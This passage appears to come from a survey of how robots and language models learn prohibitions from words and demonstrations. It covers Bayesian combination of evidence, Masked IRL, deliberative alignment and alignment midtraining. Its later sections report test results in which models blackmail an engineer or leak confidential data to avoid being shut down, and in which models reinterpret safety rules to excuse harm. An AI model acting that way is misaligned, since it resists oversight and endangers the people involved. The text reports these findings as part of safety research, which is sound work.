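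A small edit to a rule can remove much of the disagreement about how to apply it. In a study by He and colleagues, a language model revised five rules, and the researchers measured how much verdicts differed across twelve ways of reading them, modelled on legal methods of interpretation. One rule required answers to "discourage and oppose" torture and similar treatment. The revised version only forbade answers to promote or condone it, and the measure of disagreement fell from 0.27 to 0.03. One possible reason is that an unrelated answer, such as a pancake recipe, does nothing to oppose torture but clearly doesn't promote it.

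Three of the five selected revisions turned a duty into a prohibition. Most of the seven people who reviewed them saw no substantial change in meaning, but a model could now stay silent about torture where the old rule required it to object. In addition, He and colleagues warn that consistent judgments may still differ from what the author intended.

The experiment doesn't show how editing one rule affects the others, because each rule was revised separately. Suppose the owner replaces "carpet" with "soft floor coverings" to protect the rug. The new rule also covers the doormat, so the robot can no longer bring in the post. Many of the conflicts in the stress test were likewise between instructions that seemed sensible on their own. After an edit, the owner therefore needs to test other tasks as well as the one that went wrong.

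A demonstration can correct the false ban on the study only if it goes through the study. This correction can have side effects too. If the robot brushes against a curtain on the way, a learner that assumes the expert makes no mistakes will infer that touching the curtain is allowed. If the constraint is a neural network, retraining it may also change whether it forbids places the new demonstration never visited.

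If the constraint is too narrow, as with a missing ban on the balcony, an owner who has noticed the gap can fix it by adding one sentence, which takes far less effort than giving more demonstrations.

Old evidence also causes problems when the owner's wishes change. In a cooking simulation, Silver and colleagues repeatedly changed the user's preferences. A robot that kept all its earlier feedback did worse after each change, while one that cleared its record each time recovered quickly. An owner who no longer minds the robot on the carpet can delete the sentence prohibiting it. With recordings, somebody has to work out which ones are out of date, because discarding them all would also remove the evidence for prohibitions that still apply.

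Either repair needs testing in situations the robot has not trained on, because training on the test scenarios can hide a fault without removing it.

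## Using words to settle what demonstrations leave open

An owner can use both language and demonstrations to teach a robot what is off limits. Three runs through the kitchen don't show whether the study is off limits too, but a sentence about the carpet can help clarify that. Demonstrations can also clarify sentences. "Keep off the carpet" doesn't specify whether the doormat counts, and a single run across the doormat would show that it is allowed. Developers of language models combine written principles with example conversations for much the same reason.

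### One formula for both kinds of evidence

If D stands for the demonstrations, u for the sentence and C for a possible constraint, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(C\mid D,u)\;\propto\;P(C)\;P(D\mid C)\;P(u\mid C).$$

P(C) is the probability of the constraint before any teaching, P(D | C) is the probability of the demonstrations if C holds, and P(u | C) is the probability that a speaker with C in mind would say u. The robot multiplies these three probabilities for each candidate constraint, then divides each product by the sum of all the products. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, multiply probabilities the same way for any mixture of evidence about a reward, including instructions such as "Avoid the rug", and the approach also works for constraints. Multiplying assumes that, for a given constraint, what the owner says doesn't depend on what the owner has shown.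 This assumption can fail because an owner who has just led the robot through the study may not bother to mention the study.

In the living room, the kitchen runs have the probabilities worked out earlier. Those for the sentence are illustrative.

| Off limits | Three kitchen runs | Saying "Keep off the carpet" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0012 | 0.01 | 0.00001 |
| Carpet | 0.125 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
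| Carpet and study | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The runs alone favour a ban on both places by 8 to 1, and the sentence favours a ban on the carpet alone by 16 to 1. Together, they make the carpet-only ban, which is the correct one, twice as likely as the ban on both, assuming the candidates were equally likely at first. If each place instead started with a 10% chance of being off limits, the odds for the carpet alone would be 18 to 1.

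The sentence shifts the odds only once, but each further kitchen run doubles the odds that the study is off limits too. After a fourth run the two constraints are equally likely, and after a fifth the false ban is more likely again. An owner who goes through the kitchen out of habit can therefore cancel the effect of the sentence without meaning to. It would take more runs to outweigh a more explicit sentence, such as "Only the carpet is off limits," because an owner who had also banned the study would hardly ever say it.

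Jeon and colleagues' model also gives a way to calculate P(u | C) instead of guessing it. The speaker in their model chooses among several possible sentences, and is more likely to choose a sentence if the behaviour it permits would earn more reward on average. For example, "Do not go into the water" permits standing still, but a speaker who wanted the robot to stand still would have said so.

Suppose the owner can say either "Keep off the carpet" or "Keep off the carpet and the study". The extra words are as much trouble as 1.4 steps, a cost that Jeon and colleagues' model leaves out, and a trip through a forbidden study is as bad as 8.7 extra steps. With β = 1 and the balcony left out, the probabilities of the shorter sentence are

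$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-1.4}}\approx 0.80\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{1}{1+e^{\,8.7/2-1.4}}\approx 0.05 .$$

The first probability is for an owner who has banned only the carpet, and the second is for an owner who has banned the carpet and the study. The 8.7 is halved because a robot that hears only about the carpet would go through the study half the time. If a trip through the study were only as bad as 3 extra steps, the second probability would be almost a half, and the sentence could no longer outweigh three kitchen runs. An owner's silence about a room is therefore good evidence that the room is allowed only if the owner has thought of the room and would mind a mistake.

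A language model can estimate how likely a speaker's words are for a much larger range of sentences. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, use one to infer a person's goal, though not a constraint. Their system generates a plan for each possible goal and picks out a few important actions the person might mention. The language model then estimates how likely the person would be to describe those actions in the words they used. If somebody puts three plates on a table and asks for "the forks and knives", the assistant has to infer how many to bring. The system did better than one that used only the person's actions and one that took instructions literally.

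Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also warn that an assistant must not treat its own behaviour as evidence. An assistant that has stood still so far could wrongly conclude that the person has a goal that requires no help. Similarly, a household robot that avoids the study as a precaution could wrongly count its own detours as further evidence that it is banned from the room.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that two sources of evidence about a reward leave less ambiguity together than either does alone, provided each can settle something the other can't. This is a general reason to expect that combining language with demonstrations will help. However, the paper finds that most of the sources it examines leave similar ambiguities when they come from a single environment.

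### Masked IRL

A sentence can also specify which features of the situation a learner should consider. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses language this way in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a reward from demonstrations. In the paper's tests, a robot arm carries a coffee mug past a table, a laptop and a person. Nineteen numbers describe the state, including the position and angle of the robot's hand and the positions of the laptop and the person. Each demonstration comes with an instruction, such as "Stay away from the laptop."

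The method has four steps:

1. If the instruction is unclear, such as "Stay away", a language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points. It then writes a fuller instruction that would explain the difference, or several if more than one is plausible.
2. A language model marks each of the 19 numbers as relevant to the instruction (m = 1) or irrelevant (m = 0). This list is the mask.
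3. A neural network learns a reward that explains the demonstrations, with a penalty for depending on anything irrelevant.
4. The robot chooses the trajectory with the highest total reward for the instruction it receives.

The penalty in the third step is

$$L_{\text{mask}}=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{s\in\tau}\sum_{j=1}^{19}(1-m_j)\,\big|\,r(s^{(j)}\mid u)-r(s\mid u)\big|\Big],$$

where s⁽ʲ⁾ is the state s with random noise added to its j-th number. If the laptop is irrelevant, changing its position should leave the reward unchanged, and the network pays for any difference. Training minimises this penalty, multiplied by a chosen weight, plus the usual measure of how badly the reward explains the demonstrations.

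In the living room, the shortest path crosses the carpet and the owner's run doesn't, so the first step would probably turn "Stay away" into "Stay away from the carpet". The mask would then mark the study as irrelevant, along with the dog that was asleep on the carpet in every recording. This would make the robot much less likely to learn a false ban on either. But if the owner had banned the study too and forgotten to mention it, the mask would also make the robot less likely to learn that ban from the runs.

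Hwang and colleagues tested the method on simulated people who cared about up to five features, such as the mug's distance from the laptop and whether it stayed upright. For each feature, a person wanted more, wanted less or didn't care, which gives 242 possible preferences. The researchers measured how often the learned reward scored the better of two unseen trajectories higher. An earlier method, which gave the network the instruction without a mask, needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do equally well.

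The researchers also tried the mask as a hard filter that set every number marked irrelevant to zero. This worked fairly well when the masks were correct, but poorly with masks from the language model, especially as the number of demonstrations grew. The filter deletes a wrongly marked number, while the penalty still lets the network use that number if it explains the demonstrations well enough.

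Hwang and colleagues made instructions unclear by leaving out either the object ("Stay close") or the relation to it ("Table"). The language model's suggestions included the intended instruction 76.4% of the time. The table shows how clarification affected the masks' *precision*, the share of the numbers marked relevant that were relevant, and *recall*, the share of the relevant numbers that the model marked.

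| Instruction | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| Clarified by the language model | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Clear from the start | 0.79 | 1.00 |

The slight fall in recall matters more for prohibitions than the rise in precision. An irrelevant number left in the mask may lead the robot to learn something unnecessary, but a mask that omits the laptop's position for "Stay away from the laptop" trains the robot to ignore the laptop. The model never made that mistake when the instructions were clear, so naming the object is well worth the owner's effort. The reward tests may also overstate the benefit of clarification, because the researchers trained on the most accurate of five rounds of suggestions.

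Two experts recorded 1,200 demonstrations of 50 preferences by guiding a real robot arm by hand. When tested on new preferences, Masked IRL chose trajectories closer to the best available ones than the method without a mask did. The gap was 45% smaller, or 59% smaller with correct masks.

Masked IRL learns preferences about distance, not hard constraints. It turns "Stay away from the laptop" into a reward for being further from the laptop, which other rewards can outweigh. An engineer could in principle add Masked IRL's penalty to a network that learns forbidden states, but Hwang and colleagues did not test this.

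### Other ways to share the work

*From Language to Goals* (Fu, Korattikara and colleagues, 2019) presents the method without a mask, which uses demonstrations to teach a robot what words mean. A neural network takes images of the robot's surroundings and a command such as "go to the fruit bowl" and returns a reward. Training adjusts the network until the best behaviour under its reward matches the demonstrations. After training on 1,004 tasks in simulated houses, with ten demonstrations each, the robot received only a command. The table compares its success rate with that of a robot that had learned to copy the expert's actions directly.

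| Method | Training tasks | New tasks, same houses | New houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied policy | 40% | 20% | 9% |
| Inferred reward | 67% | 52% | 36% |

A robot that has learned the goal of a command can plan a new route in an unfamiliar house. But these figures hold only if the robot can calculate the best route exactly. When it had to find the route by trial and error without extra guidance, it succeeded in only 8% of attempts in new houses. Some commands also stayed ambiguous, for example when a house had two beds, because the robot had no new demonstration to show which one was meant.

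Yu and Mooney (2022), in *Using Both Demonstrations and Language Instructions to Efficiently Learn Robotic Tasks*, give a robot arm both a sentence and a demonstration for every new task. A demonstration of putting a cup into a red container at the front left doesn't show whether "red", "front" or "left" matters once the containers move. The sentence settles that, while the demonstration shows which object an unfamiliar word refers to. On 102 new tasks, the arm succeeded 25.8% of the time with both, 20.8% with only the demonstration and 17.1% with only the sentence. The arm that learned from demonstrations alone needed 50 more of them for each task to match the combination. All three success rates are low compared with the 69.3% reached by an arm trained directly on these tasks. The tasks concern goals rather than prohibitions, but the same problem arises when a ban could apply to either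 the carpet or the middle of the room.

The owner may not have to supply the words. *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a method in which a language model supplies them. The robot plans its best trajectory under its current reward, and the language model names one feature that explains how the owner's run differs from it. The language model then writes code to measure that feature, and ordinary reward inference gives it a weight. The cycle repeats until the planned trajectory is close enough to the owner's. In one test, the researchers moved the lava on a small grid after training. On a scale from 0 for the worst trajectory to 1 for the best, the method scored 1.00. A language model that proposed a reward without seeing a demonstration scored 0.81, and a learner that used the whole state without a language model scored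 0.55. When an arm had to keep a mug away from a person who had moved, the method and the language model alone both scored 0.53.

In the living room, the first round would correctly pick out the carpet. But the study and the kitchen are then equally good, so the robot's next plan might go through the study. If the cycle continued, the language model could name the study as the difference, and the false ban would return. In the simulations, Peng and colleagues avoided this kind of error by comparing trajectories on the features that mattered, but a real robot wouldn't have that information. They also note that the method works only when the language model's predictions match what the person wants, so it is unlikely to help with an unusual household rule.

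*Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (2024) uses a language model to look for a hidden preference, such as "avoid electronics", when behaviour changes in a way that the instruction can't explain. This could help with prohibitions that an owner follows but doesn't think to mention.

### From graded risk to hard constraints

A language model can also supply P(C), the probability of a prohibition before any demonstration. Chen, Dominguez-Kuhne and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic-Metric Bayesian Risk Fields*, had ChatGPT 5 rate how safe about 60,000 pairs of objects are together, for example a cup and a laptop. They combined these ratings with seven short videos of a person moving objects safely around others. For a pair of objects φ at distance d, the safety score is

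$$v(d,\varphi)=P(\hat d<d\mid\text{safe},\varphi)\;P(\text{safe}\mid\varphi).$$

The first factor is the share of safe handling in the videos in which the objects were closer together than d. The second comes from the language model. The planner keeps the robot far enough away for the score to reach 0.1, which turns a graded risk into a fixed boundary.

If the language model rates a pair as certainly unsafe, the second factor is zero and no video can raise the score. Chen and colleagues found this too cautious, so they replace the rating p with

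$$1-e^{-0.5d}(1-p),$$

where d is in metres. A rating of 0 then becomes 0.05 at 10 centimetres and 0.39 at one metre. The same difficulty can arise in the formula for the carpet, because a constraint with a prior probability of zero stays impossible whatever the owner says or shows.

Fourteen people rated the results of 16 robot trials. They gave the best rating to the method 134 times out of 224, to a person operating the robot by remote control 62 times, and to two robot policies trained on about 30 human demonstrations 13 and 14 times. The method also used an explicit planner, which the two policies lacked, so the language model's ratings may account for only part of the difference.

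In *GeoManip* (Tang, Pan et al., 2025), a model turns instructions into explicit geometric constraints, such as keeping a knife blade perpendicular to a carrot. Some constraints must hold along the whole path. The user can adjust the constraints in words, and the system can also derive them from a video demonstration. But the planner treats each constraint as a penalty and minimises the average, so its plan can still violate one.

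Two methods for avoiding forbidden states each rely on only one kind of teaching. *Learning Keypoint Constraints from Visual Demonstrations for Safe Motion Planning* (2026) infers limits on distances and angles from videos, such as one of a person inserting a hammer. It deliberately uses no language, to avoid invented constraints and badly worded prompts. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) uses sentences such as "avoid the milk box and the wine bottle" to restrict a controller that would otherwise ignore them.

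In *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* (Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues, 2026), a person states the prohibition as a formula, and the robot learns its task from demonstrations. It represents the task as a probabilistic automaton, a compact model that assigns probabilities to sequences of events. The algorithm enforces the formula throughout learning, which guarantees that the model never includes a sequence that breaks it. However, demonstrations can't correct a formula that was written wrongly.

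### When word and example conflict

Suppose the owner says "Keep off the carpet" and then steers the robot across it. Under the basic maximum likelihood method, the crossing rules out a ban. If the robot also assumes that nobody would say the sentence without a ban, every candidate has zero probability and the formula gives no answer.

Allowing for mistakes restores an answer but makes it depend on guesses. Suppose again that an owner who has banned the carpet still crosses it in 5% of runs, and that an owner who hasn't banned it says the sentence 1% of the time. The odds in favour of a ban after one crossing are

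$$\frac{0.8\times 0.05}{0.01\times 0.787}\approx 5 .$$

A second crossing reverses the verdict, to about 3 to 1 against a ban.

Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, argue that when a person's words and actions conflict, a robot shouldn't simply multiply the probabilities it infers from each. In their example, Alice says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. She may have mentioned the toast only to impress her friends, or she may want to eat healthily and keep giving in. A robot that trusts her words and one that trusts her actions would both be confident, and at least one would be wrong. Multiplying leaves every candidate reward with a very low probability, and rescaling these probabilities can make an arbitrary candidate look likely. They would rather have the robot spread its belief over a wider range of rewards,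 including compromises between the two.

They apply this to booking a flight. Alice asks for the shortest flight but has usually bought cheap ones, and the options range from nine hours for $1 to one hour for $9. The assistant should treat every option as possible and ask her before it books. To decide when to pause, Krasheninnikov and colleagues measure how much an action a would reduce what the robot could still achieve later:

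$$\text{Impact}(s,a)=\mathbb E_r\big[\max\big(Q_r(s,\varnothing)-Q_r(s,a),\,0\big)\big].$$

Q_r(s, a) is the total reward the robot can still expect under a possible reward r after taking action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing. The robot subtracts a multiple of this impact when it chooses each action, not when it judges a whole plan, so it can start on a plan and stop before a step that would be hard to undo. One drawback is that a robot that considers more possible rewards gets less guidance from any of them.

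For the carpet, this reasoning favours obeying the sentence until the owner has answered a question, because going round adds two steps, while muddy tracks may be permanent. But the stricter reading isn't always safer. A robot that obeys "Never touch the knives" may leave one within a toddler's reach.

Some designers, including Watanabe and colleagues and Silver and colleagues, avoid the problem by always giving the stated rule priority over demonstrations. This makes most sense for serious prohibitions, which demonstrations convey badly and which one careless demonstration shouldn't cancel. Jeon and colleagues suggest that home robots might adapt to their users, while designers of self-driving cars may need to fix certain constraints in advance. Everyday rules are more likely to have exceptions that their authors forgot, and always giving these rules priority would hide those exceptions.

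A conflict between what the owner says and does may also mean that the robot is considering too few possible constraints. If the owner said "Keep off the carpet" on a rainy day and crossed it on a dry one, the robot should consider a ban that applies only when its wheels are wet, which would explain both the sentence and the crossing. A language model could suggest constraints like this, and the robot could then ask, "May I cross the carpet when my wheels are dry?"

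## Written principles and example conversations in training language models

Developers of language models face the owner's choice on a much larger scale. During *pretraining*, a model learns to predict the next word in a vast collection of text. Developers then usually fine-tune it on example conversations in which an assistant behaves as they want. These demonstrations leave the same kind of gap as the kitchen runs. After training on a conversation in which an assistant refuses to forge a prescription, a model may learn to refuse forgery, or to refuse anything about medicines.

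Text can clarify a prohibition in several ways, which studies often don't separate. It can state the rule ("Keep off the carpet"), explain it ("Long fibres jam the wheels"), or show reasoning that applies it to a case ("The carpet is quicker, but it's off limits, so I'll go through the kitchen"). Developers can put any of these in the example conversations or in separate documents.

### Deliberative alignment

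OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) argues that a model trained only on labelled examples has to "reverse engineer" the ideal behaviour, which wastes data and leaves the line between allowed and forbidden requests in the wrong place. Some earlier methods did use written principles, but only to label the examples, so the model never trained on the principles themselves. OpenAI's method has five steps:

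1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. Put the relevant part of the safety policy in front of a request, and let the model reason and answer.
3. Delete the policy from the record, and keep only the records that a grader with access to the policy rates highly.
4. Fine-tune the model on these records. Their reasoning refers to the policy, so the model learns to recall it unprompted.
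5. Continue with reinforcement learning, using a grader that also has the policy.

In OpenAI's example, a user writes in a simple letter-substitution code and asks how to pay for a porn site without the police finding out. o1 decodes the request, recalls the policy on helping people break the law, and refuses.

OpenAI reports that o1 complied with fewer harmful requests than GPT-4o and also refused fewer harmless ones. But o1 was a different model that reasoned before answering, and its training data both stated rules and demonstrated reasoning, so the comparison doesn't show which of these helped.

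Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, studied a version of deliberative alignment in which a reasoning model writes policy-based answers and a smaller model, of at most 14 billion parameters, trains on them. The smaller models learned to reason about safety but still gave some unsafe answers, often after such reasoning. For many of the requests a model had failed, more than half of eight new attempts were safe. The unsafe answers also stayed closer to the original model's internal states, which may mean that some of its earlier behavior survived the training. Choosing the answer furthest from the original model cut successful attacks by 28% to 35% on average across three benchmarks.

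### The same cheese, two lessons

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) train a pretrained model on many synthetic documents that discuss its Model Spec, and only then on example conversations. The documents would change each rule's prior probability in the formula that combined the owner's sentence with the kitchen runs.

The first experiment used example conversations in which an assistant states preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. These preferences could come from a liking for affordable things, a liking for American things, or just taste. One copy of Llama 3.1 8B first trained on documents that attributed the preferences to affordability, and another on documents that attributed them to American culture. Both then trained on identical cheese conversations. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion,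 while the second endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated this as closely as the published material allowed, with six models. They point out that documents in praise of America may make a model pro-American without any help from the cheese. If T measures how strongly a model shows the value, the documents change what the examples teach only if

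$$\big[T(\text{documents, examples})-T(\text{examples})\big]-\big[T(\text{documents})-T(\text{neither})\big]>0 .$$

Testing two values in six models gave twelve comparisons. Six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five showed no reliable effect. In three models, pro-American views were stronger after training on the documents alone than after training on both the documents and the cheese examples. The documents influenced the models, but they didn't reliably change how the models interpreted the examples.

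### Harmful actions in agent tests

Li and colleagues' second experiment is more relevant to prohibitions than a taste in cheese is, because it concerns acts that a model must not commit even when they would help it. The model handles a company's email, discovers that it may be replaced, and could prevent this by leaking confidential information or putting an employee in danger. The example conversations were all single chat exchanges and included no situation like this. The documents explained why fear of being shut down distorts judgment and why an agent with limited knowledge shouldn't assume that the end justifies the means. They also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence.

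The comparison group trained only on example conversations with written reasoning, which imitates the fine-tuning stage of deliberative alignment. The table shows how often the models took harmful actions, giving first the rates Li and colleagues reported and then the rates Baines and colleagues measured on the released models.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B, reported | Remeasured | Qwen3-32B, reported | Remeasured |
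|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instruction training only | 68% | 67% | 54% | 51% |
| Examples with reasoning | 48% | 48% | 14% | 14% |
| Documents, then examples with reasoning | 5% | 3% | 7% | 11% |

When remeasured, the effect on Qwen2.5 was still large, but on Qwen3, where the examples alone already did well, the advantage of the documents was only about 3 percentage points.

The documents also reduced the amount of example data needed to reach the same rate of harmful actions, by a factor of about 40 for Qwen2.5. For Qwen3, the factor was about 60 if the examples contained no reasoning and 10 if they did. These figures leave out the documents themselves, which came to 41 million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Much of the effort therefore comes before the first example, as it does when teaching a robot to understand language.

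The documents' advantage can also disappear. When Li and colleagues increased the number of examples from 1,250 to 80,000, examples with reasoning caught up on Qwen3, and both methods came close to zero harmful actions. On this test, the documents helped most when examples were scarce, though a harder test might still show a difference between the two methods.

### Rules with reasons and rules with subrules

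A developer can lengthen such a document by explaining its rules or by adding more. Li and colleagues compared three specifications with the same five core rules. The first contained only the rules, the second added the reasons behind each rule, and the third, which was as long as the second, divided each rule into many subrules. The researchers trained models on equal amounts of text for each version.

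Reasons and subrules both reduced harmful actions and what Li and colleagues call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its safety rules to excuse doing harm. A household robot would do something similar if it locked its owner out of the living room and cited the rule about protecting the carpet. The table shows how often policy misuse occurred.

| Specification | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
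|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |

Giving reasons didn't make misuse worse in these tests, even though a model that knows the purpose of a rule can argue that the purpose doesn't apply in the current case. Perhaps this was because the reasons also explained why self-serving arguments deserve suspicion. The tests covered only five rules and one kind of temptation. Li and colleagues also ran both stages of training separately for each specification, so the comparison doesn't show whether the reasons worked through the documents or through the example conversations.

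Reading a specification is also a poor way to predict its effects. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, took 66 values from Claude's constitution, trained models on examples of one value at a time, and measured how far each model moved towards the others. Similarity between the written descriptions of two values barely predicted these side effects, with a rank correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be perfect. Similarity between a model's internal activations while it applied the two values predicted them better, with a correlation of 0.45. Training a model on one principle may therefore have little effect on another that looks closely related on paper, and may shift one that looks unrelated.

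### Refusing, and giving reasons for it

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic addressed the tendency of Claude 4 models, in fictional tests, to sometimes blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Anthropic attributed this behavior mainly to the models' safety training, which had consisted largely of ordinary chat and contained no examples of an agent using tools.

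Kutasov and colleagues tried to reduce misbehaviour by demonstrating the right behaviour. They generated scenarios that closely resembled the tests and kept about 10,000 transcripts, or 30 million tokens, in which the assistant didn't take the bad option. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on them reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%.

Kutasov and colleagues then generated new answers with an extra instruction, for example to be open about uncertainty and to respect established rules, and removed the instruction before training. The assistant still declined the bad act, but it discussed its ethical obligations more often. The best version of this data reduced misbehaviour to about 3%, and a larger set of about 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1%. They use "reasoning" to mean the explanation the user can read. Unlike in deliberative alignment, they switched off the model's private reasoning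 for this data.

A very different dataset of only 3 million tokens did as well as the 85 million. It contains conversations in which the user has the dilemma and the assistant gives advice. In one, a security engineer at a power grid wants automatic defences to act more often without human approval. The assistant declines to name a threshold, explains why people should make that decision, and suggests ways to speed up approval.

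The advice format alone doesn't explain why training on advice worked better than training on near-copies of the test. Claude had also rewritten every advice answer to fit the relevant section of the constitution. Without this step, misbehaviour was 19%, hardly better than before training. The content of the answers therefore mattered much more than the format. The rewriting may have changed what the assistant recommended as well as how it explained itself, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the explanations.

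After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on near-copies of a test, its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. Together, the documents and stories lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although they weren't about blackmail. Models learned the content of the constitution better from documents than from the same material rewritten as questions and answers.

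Li and colleagues' study came from Anthropic's fellows programme and shares several authors with *Teaching Claude Why*. Anthropic uses the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* on its commercial models, and outsiders can't repeat those experiments on the same models and data. Tests by other groups are therefore especially valuable as evidence.

### Does the reason do the work?

de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, built a small version of the experiment. They fine-tuned a model on maths answers with the final result in a box and checked whether it also boxed its answers to other questions, such as requests for gift ideas. In some versions, every training answer began with an added sentence.

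| Sentence before each training answer | Boxed answers outside maths |
|---|---|
| None | 10.3% |
| A neutral remark that the question belongs to a larger set | 62.5% |
| "I always put my final answer in" a box | 94.5% |

De la Fuente and Conmy call the last sentence a reason, but it states a rule without explaining why anyone would want boxes. So stating a rule within the examples can be enough to carry a behaviour to new topics. This seems to work because the model learns to write the sentence and then acts consistently with it.

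The neutral remark is harder to account for, and de la Fuente and Conmy have no explanation. Other filler sentences produced rates between 21.5% and 62.5%. Some of the benefit that researchers credit to reasons may therefore come simply from making the examples look less like ordinary maths answers. A study that only compares examples with reasons to examples with no added text would miss this.

A further test, about animal welfare, kept the practical advice in the training answers the same but varied the reasons given for it. One set of answers cited the suffering of animals, and another gave ordinary practical reasons. Models trained on the first set showed more concern for animals on new questions. Trainers who give a reason other than their real one should therefore expect the model to learn the reason they gave.

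### When examples contradict the documents

The main experiment of Baines and colleagues is set in an invented trading world, where a model assigns crews to trade runs. It can either pick the cheapest crew or follow a charter that shares out the work by fixed rules. GLM-4.5-Air, a 110-billion-parameter model, first trained on 190 million tokens of documents about clerks who follow the charter. It then trained on 8,192 examples in which the crew required by the charter was also the cheapest. When the charter later required a crew that was not the cheapest, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. A copy that had trained on documents about profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

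The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with cases that contradicted the documents. The model trained on the charter now followed it 13% of the time, and the one trained on profit chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time.

Only 2% of the examples gave evidence about which motive the trainers wanted, and all 164 of them favored the same one. The other 98% fit both motives equally well, so the result is less strange than the 2% figure suggests. A new employee who had read the charter but only saw colleagues break it when following it cost money might draw the same conclusion. The outcome is still just as bad for a developer whose data contains a few careless examples. Asking the model about its rules wouldn't reveal the change, because it still described and endorsed the charter in conversation.

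The documents do offer some protection. In a version of the email test, 2% of contrary examples raised the rate of harmful actions from 6% to 31% in a Qwen2.5 model that had trained on the documents. Without the documents, it rose from 44% to 65%.

Baines and colleagues also tested rules that a model had read about but never seen demonstrated. This matters most for prohibitions like the one about the cat and the washing machine. In this test, all the examples followed the charter but covered only five of its seven clauses. On the other two, training on the documents raised correct choices from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% in a smaller Gemma model. Many of the documents contained worked cases, and the gains shrank when the researchers replaced those for the two clauses with general descriptions. This suggests that models learn more from a story about a clerk applying a clause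 than from a statement that clerks apply it.

Demonstrating some rules can even weaken a model's use of others. Another experiment trained models on documents about "Python 4", a fictional programming language, and then on programs that demonstrated half of its unusual rules. GLM-4.5-Air's use of the undemonstrated rules fell from 75% to 50% in tests designed to call for them. A rule's absence from the programs may have counted as evidence against it, as in the kitchen runs.

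OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports less encouraging results for training on documents. One model trained on 340 million tokens of fictional scenarios in which AI systems behave well, another on scenarios in which they behave badly, and a third on neither. All three then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and similar tasks. The scenarios affected answers to multiple-choice questions that resembled them. On realistic chat tests, the two models trained on scenarios outperformed the third by similar amounts, and on agent tests all three did about equally well overall.

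OpenAI's result is weaker evidence against Li and colleagues' method than it first appears, because the scenarios didn't set out a specification. OpenAI also deliberately left out safety training, so there were no later example conversations that the documents could clarify. Li and colleagues had themselves found that documents alone did much worse than documents followed by examples. OpenAI's result does count against the hope that a model will behave well just because it has read about AI systems that do.

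It is also unclear how well the effect survives later training. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, the effect lasted through reinforcement learning, but that training rewarded harmless behaviour. When Baines and colleagues replaced the ambiguous examples with reinforcement learning on the same assignments, the charter documents' effect fell from 34% to 8%. Models that reasoned first sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheapest crew.

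*Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) compared training on documents about compassion for animals with training on questions and answers on the same theme. The documents led to a score of 77% on a test of moral reasoning, compared with 40% for the questions and answers, but the lead disappeared after fine-tuning on 5,000 unrelated examples. The comparison also favored the documents, which had 5.1 million relevant tokens, while the questions and answers had 0.2 million.

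De la Fuente and Conmy likewise found that harmless later training could erase the behaviour taught by Li and colleagues' example conversations. The behaviour survived better in models that had trained on the documents first. They also found that training on these conversations, which Claude had written, made Qwen3 worse at difficult science questions. Mixing in Qwen3's own answers to ordinary requests from the start prevented most of this loss and kept harmful actions rare.

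Training on behaviour alone can generalise well. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios that targeted beneficial traits. The improvements extended beyond the subjects used in training and persisted under adversarial pressure. The model received rewards for its own attempts instead of copying someone else's, so the poor results from copied refusals may be due more to those refusals than to teaching through behaviour.

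### Instructions that explain an example away

If an owner says "Cross the carpet just this once" and then steers the robot across it, the crossing is little evidence that the carpet is allowed in general, because the instruction already explains it. *Inoculation prompting* uses this idea to train a language model on flawed examples without passing on the flaw. Developers add an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour during training and remove the instruction afterwards.

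Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Without an added instruction, the model learned both habits. When each training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English, though still often in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish with normal lettering.

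Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, which leaves less for training to change. The arithmetic of training supports this. If a model gives probability p to the next word in an example, training raises log p, and the push on that word's score z is

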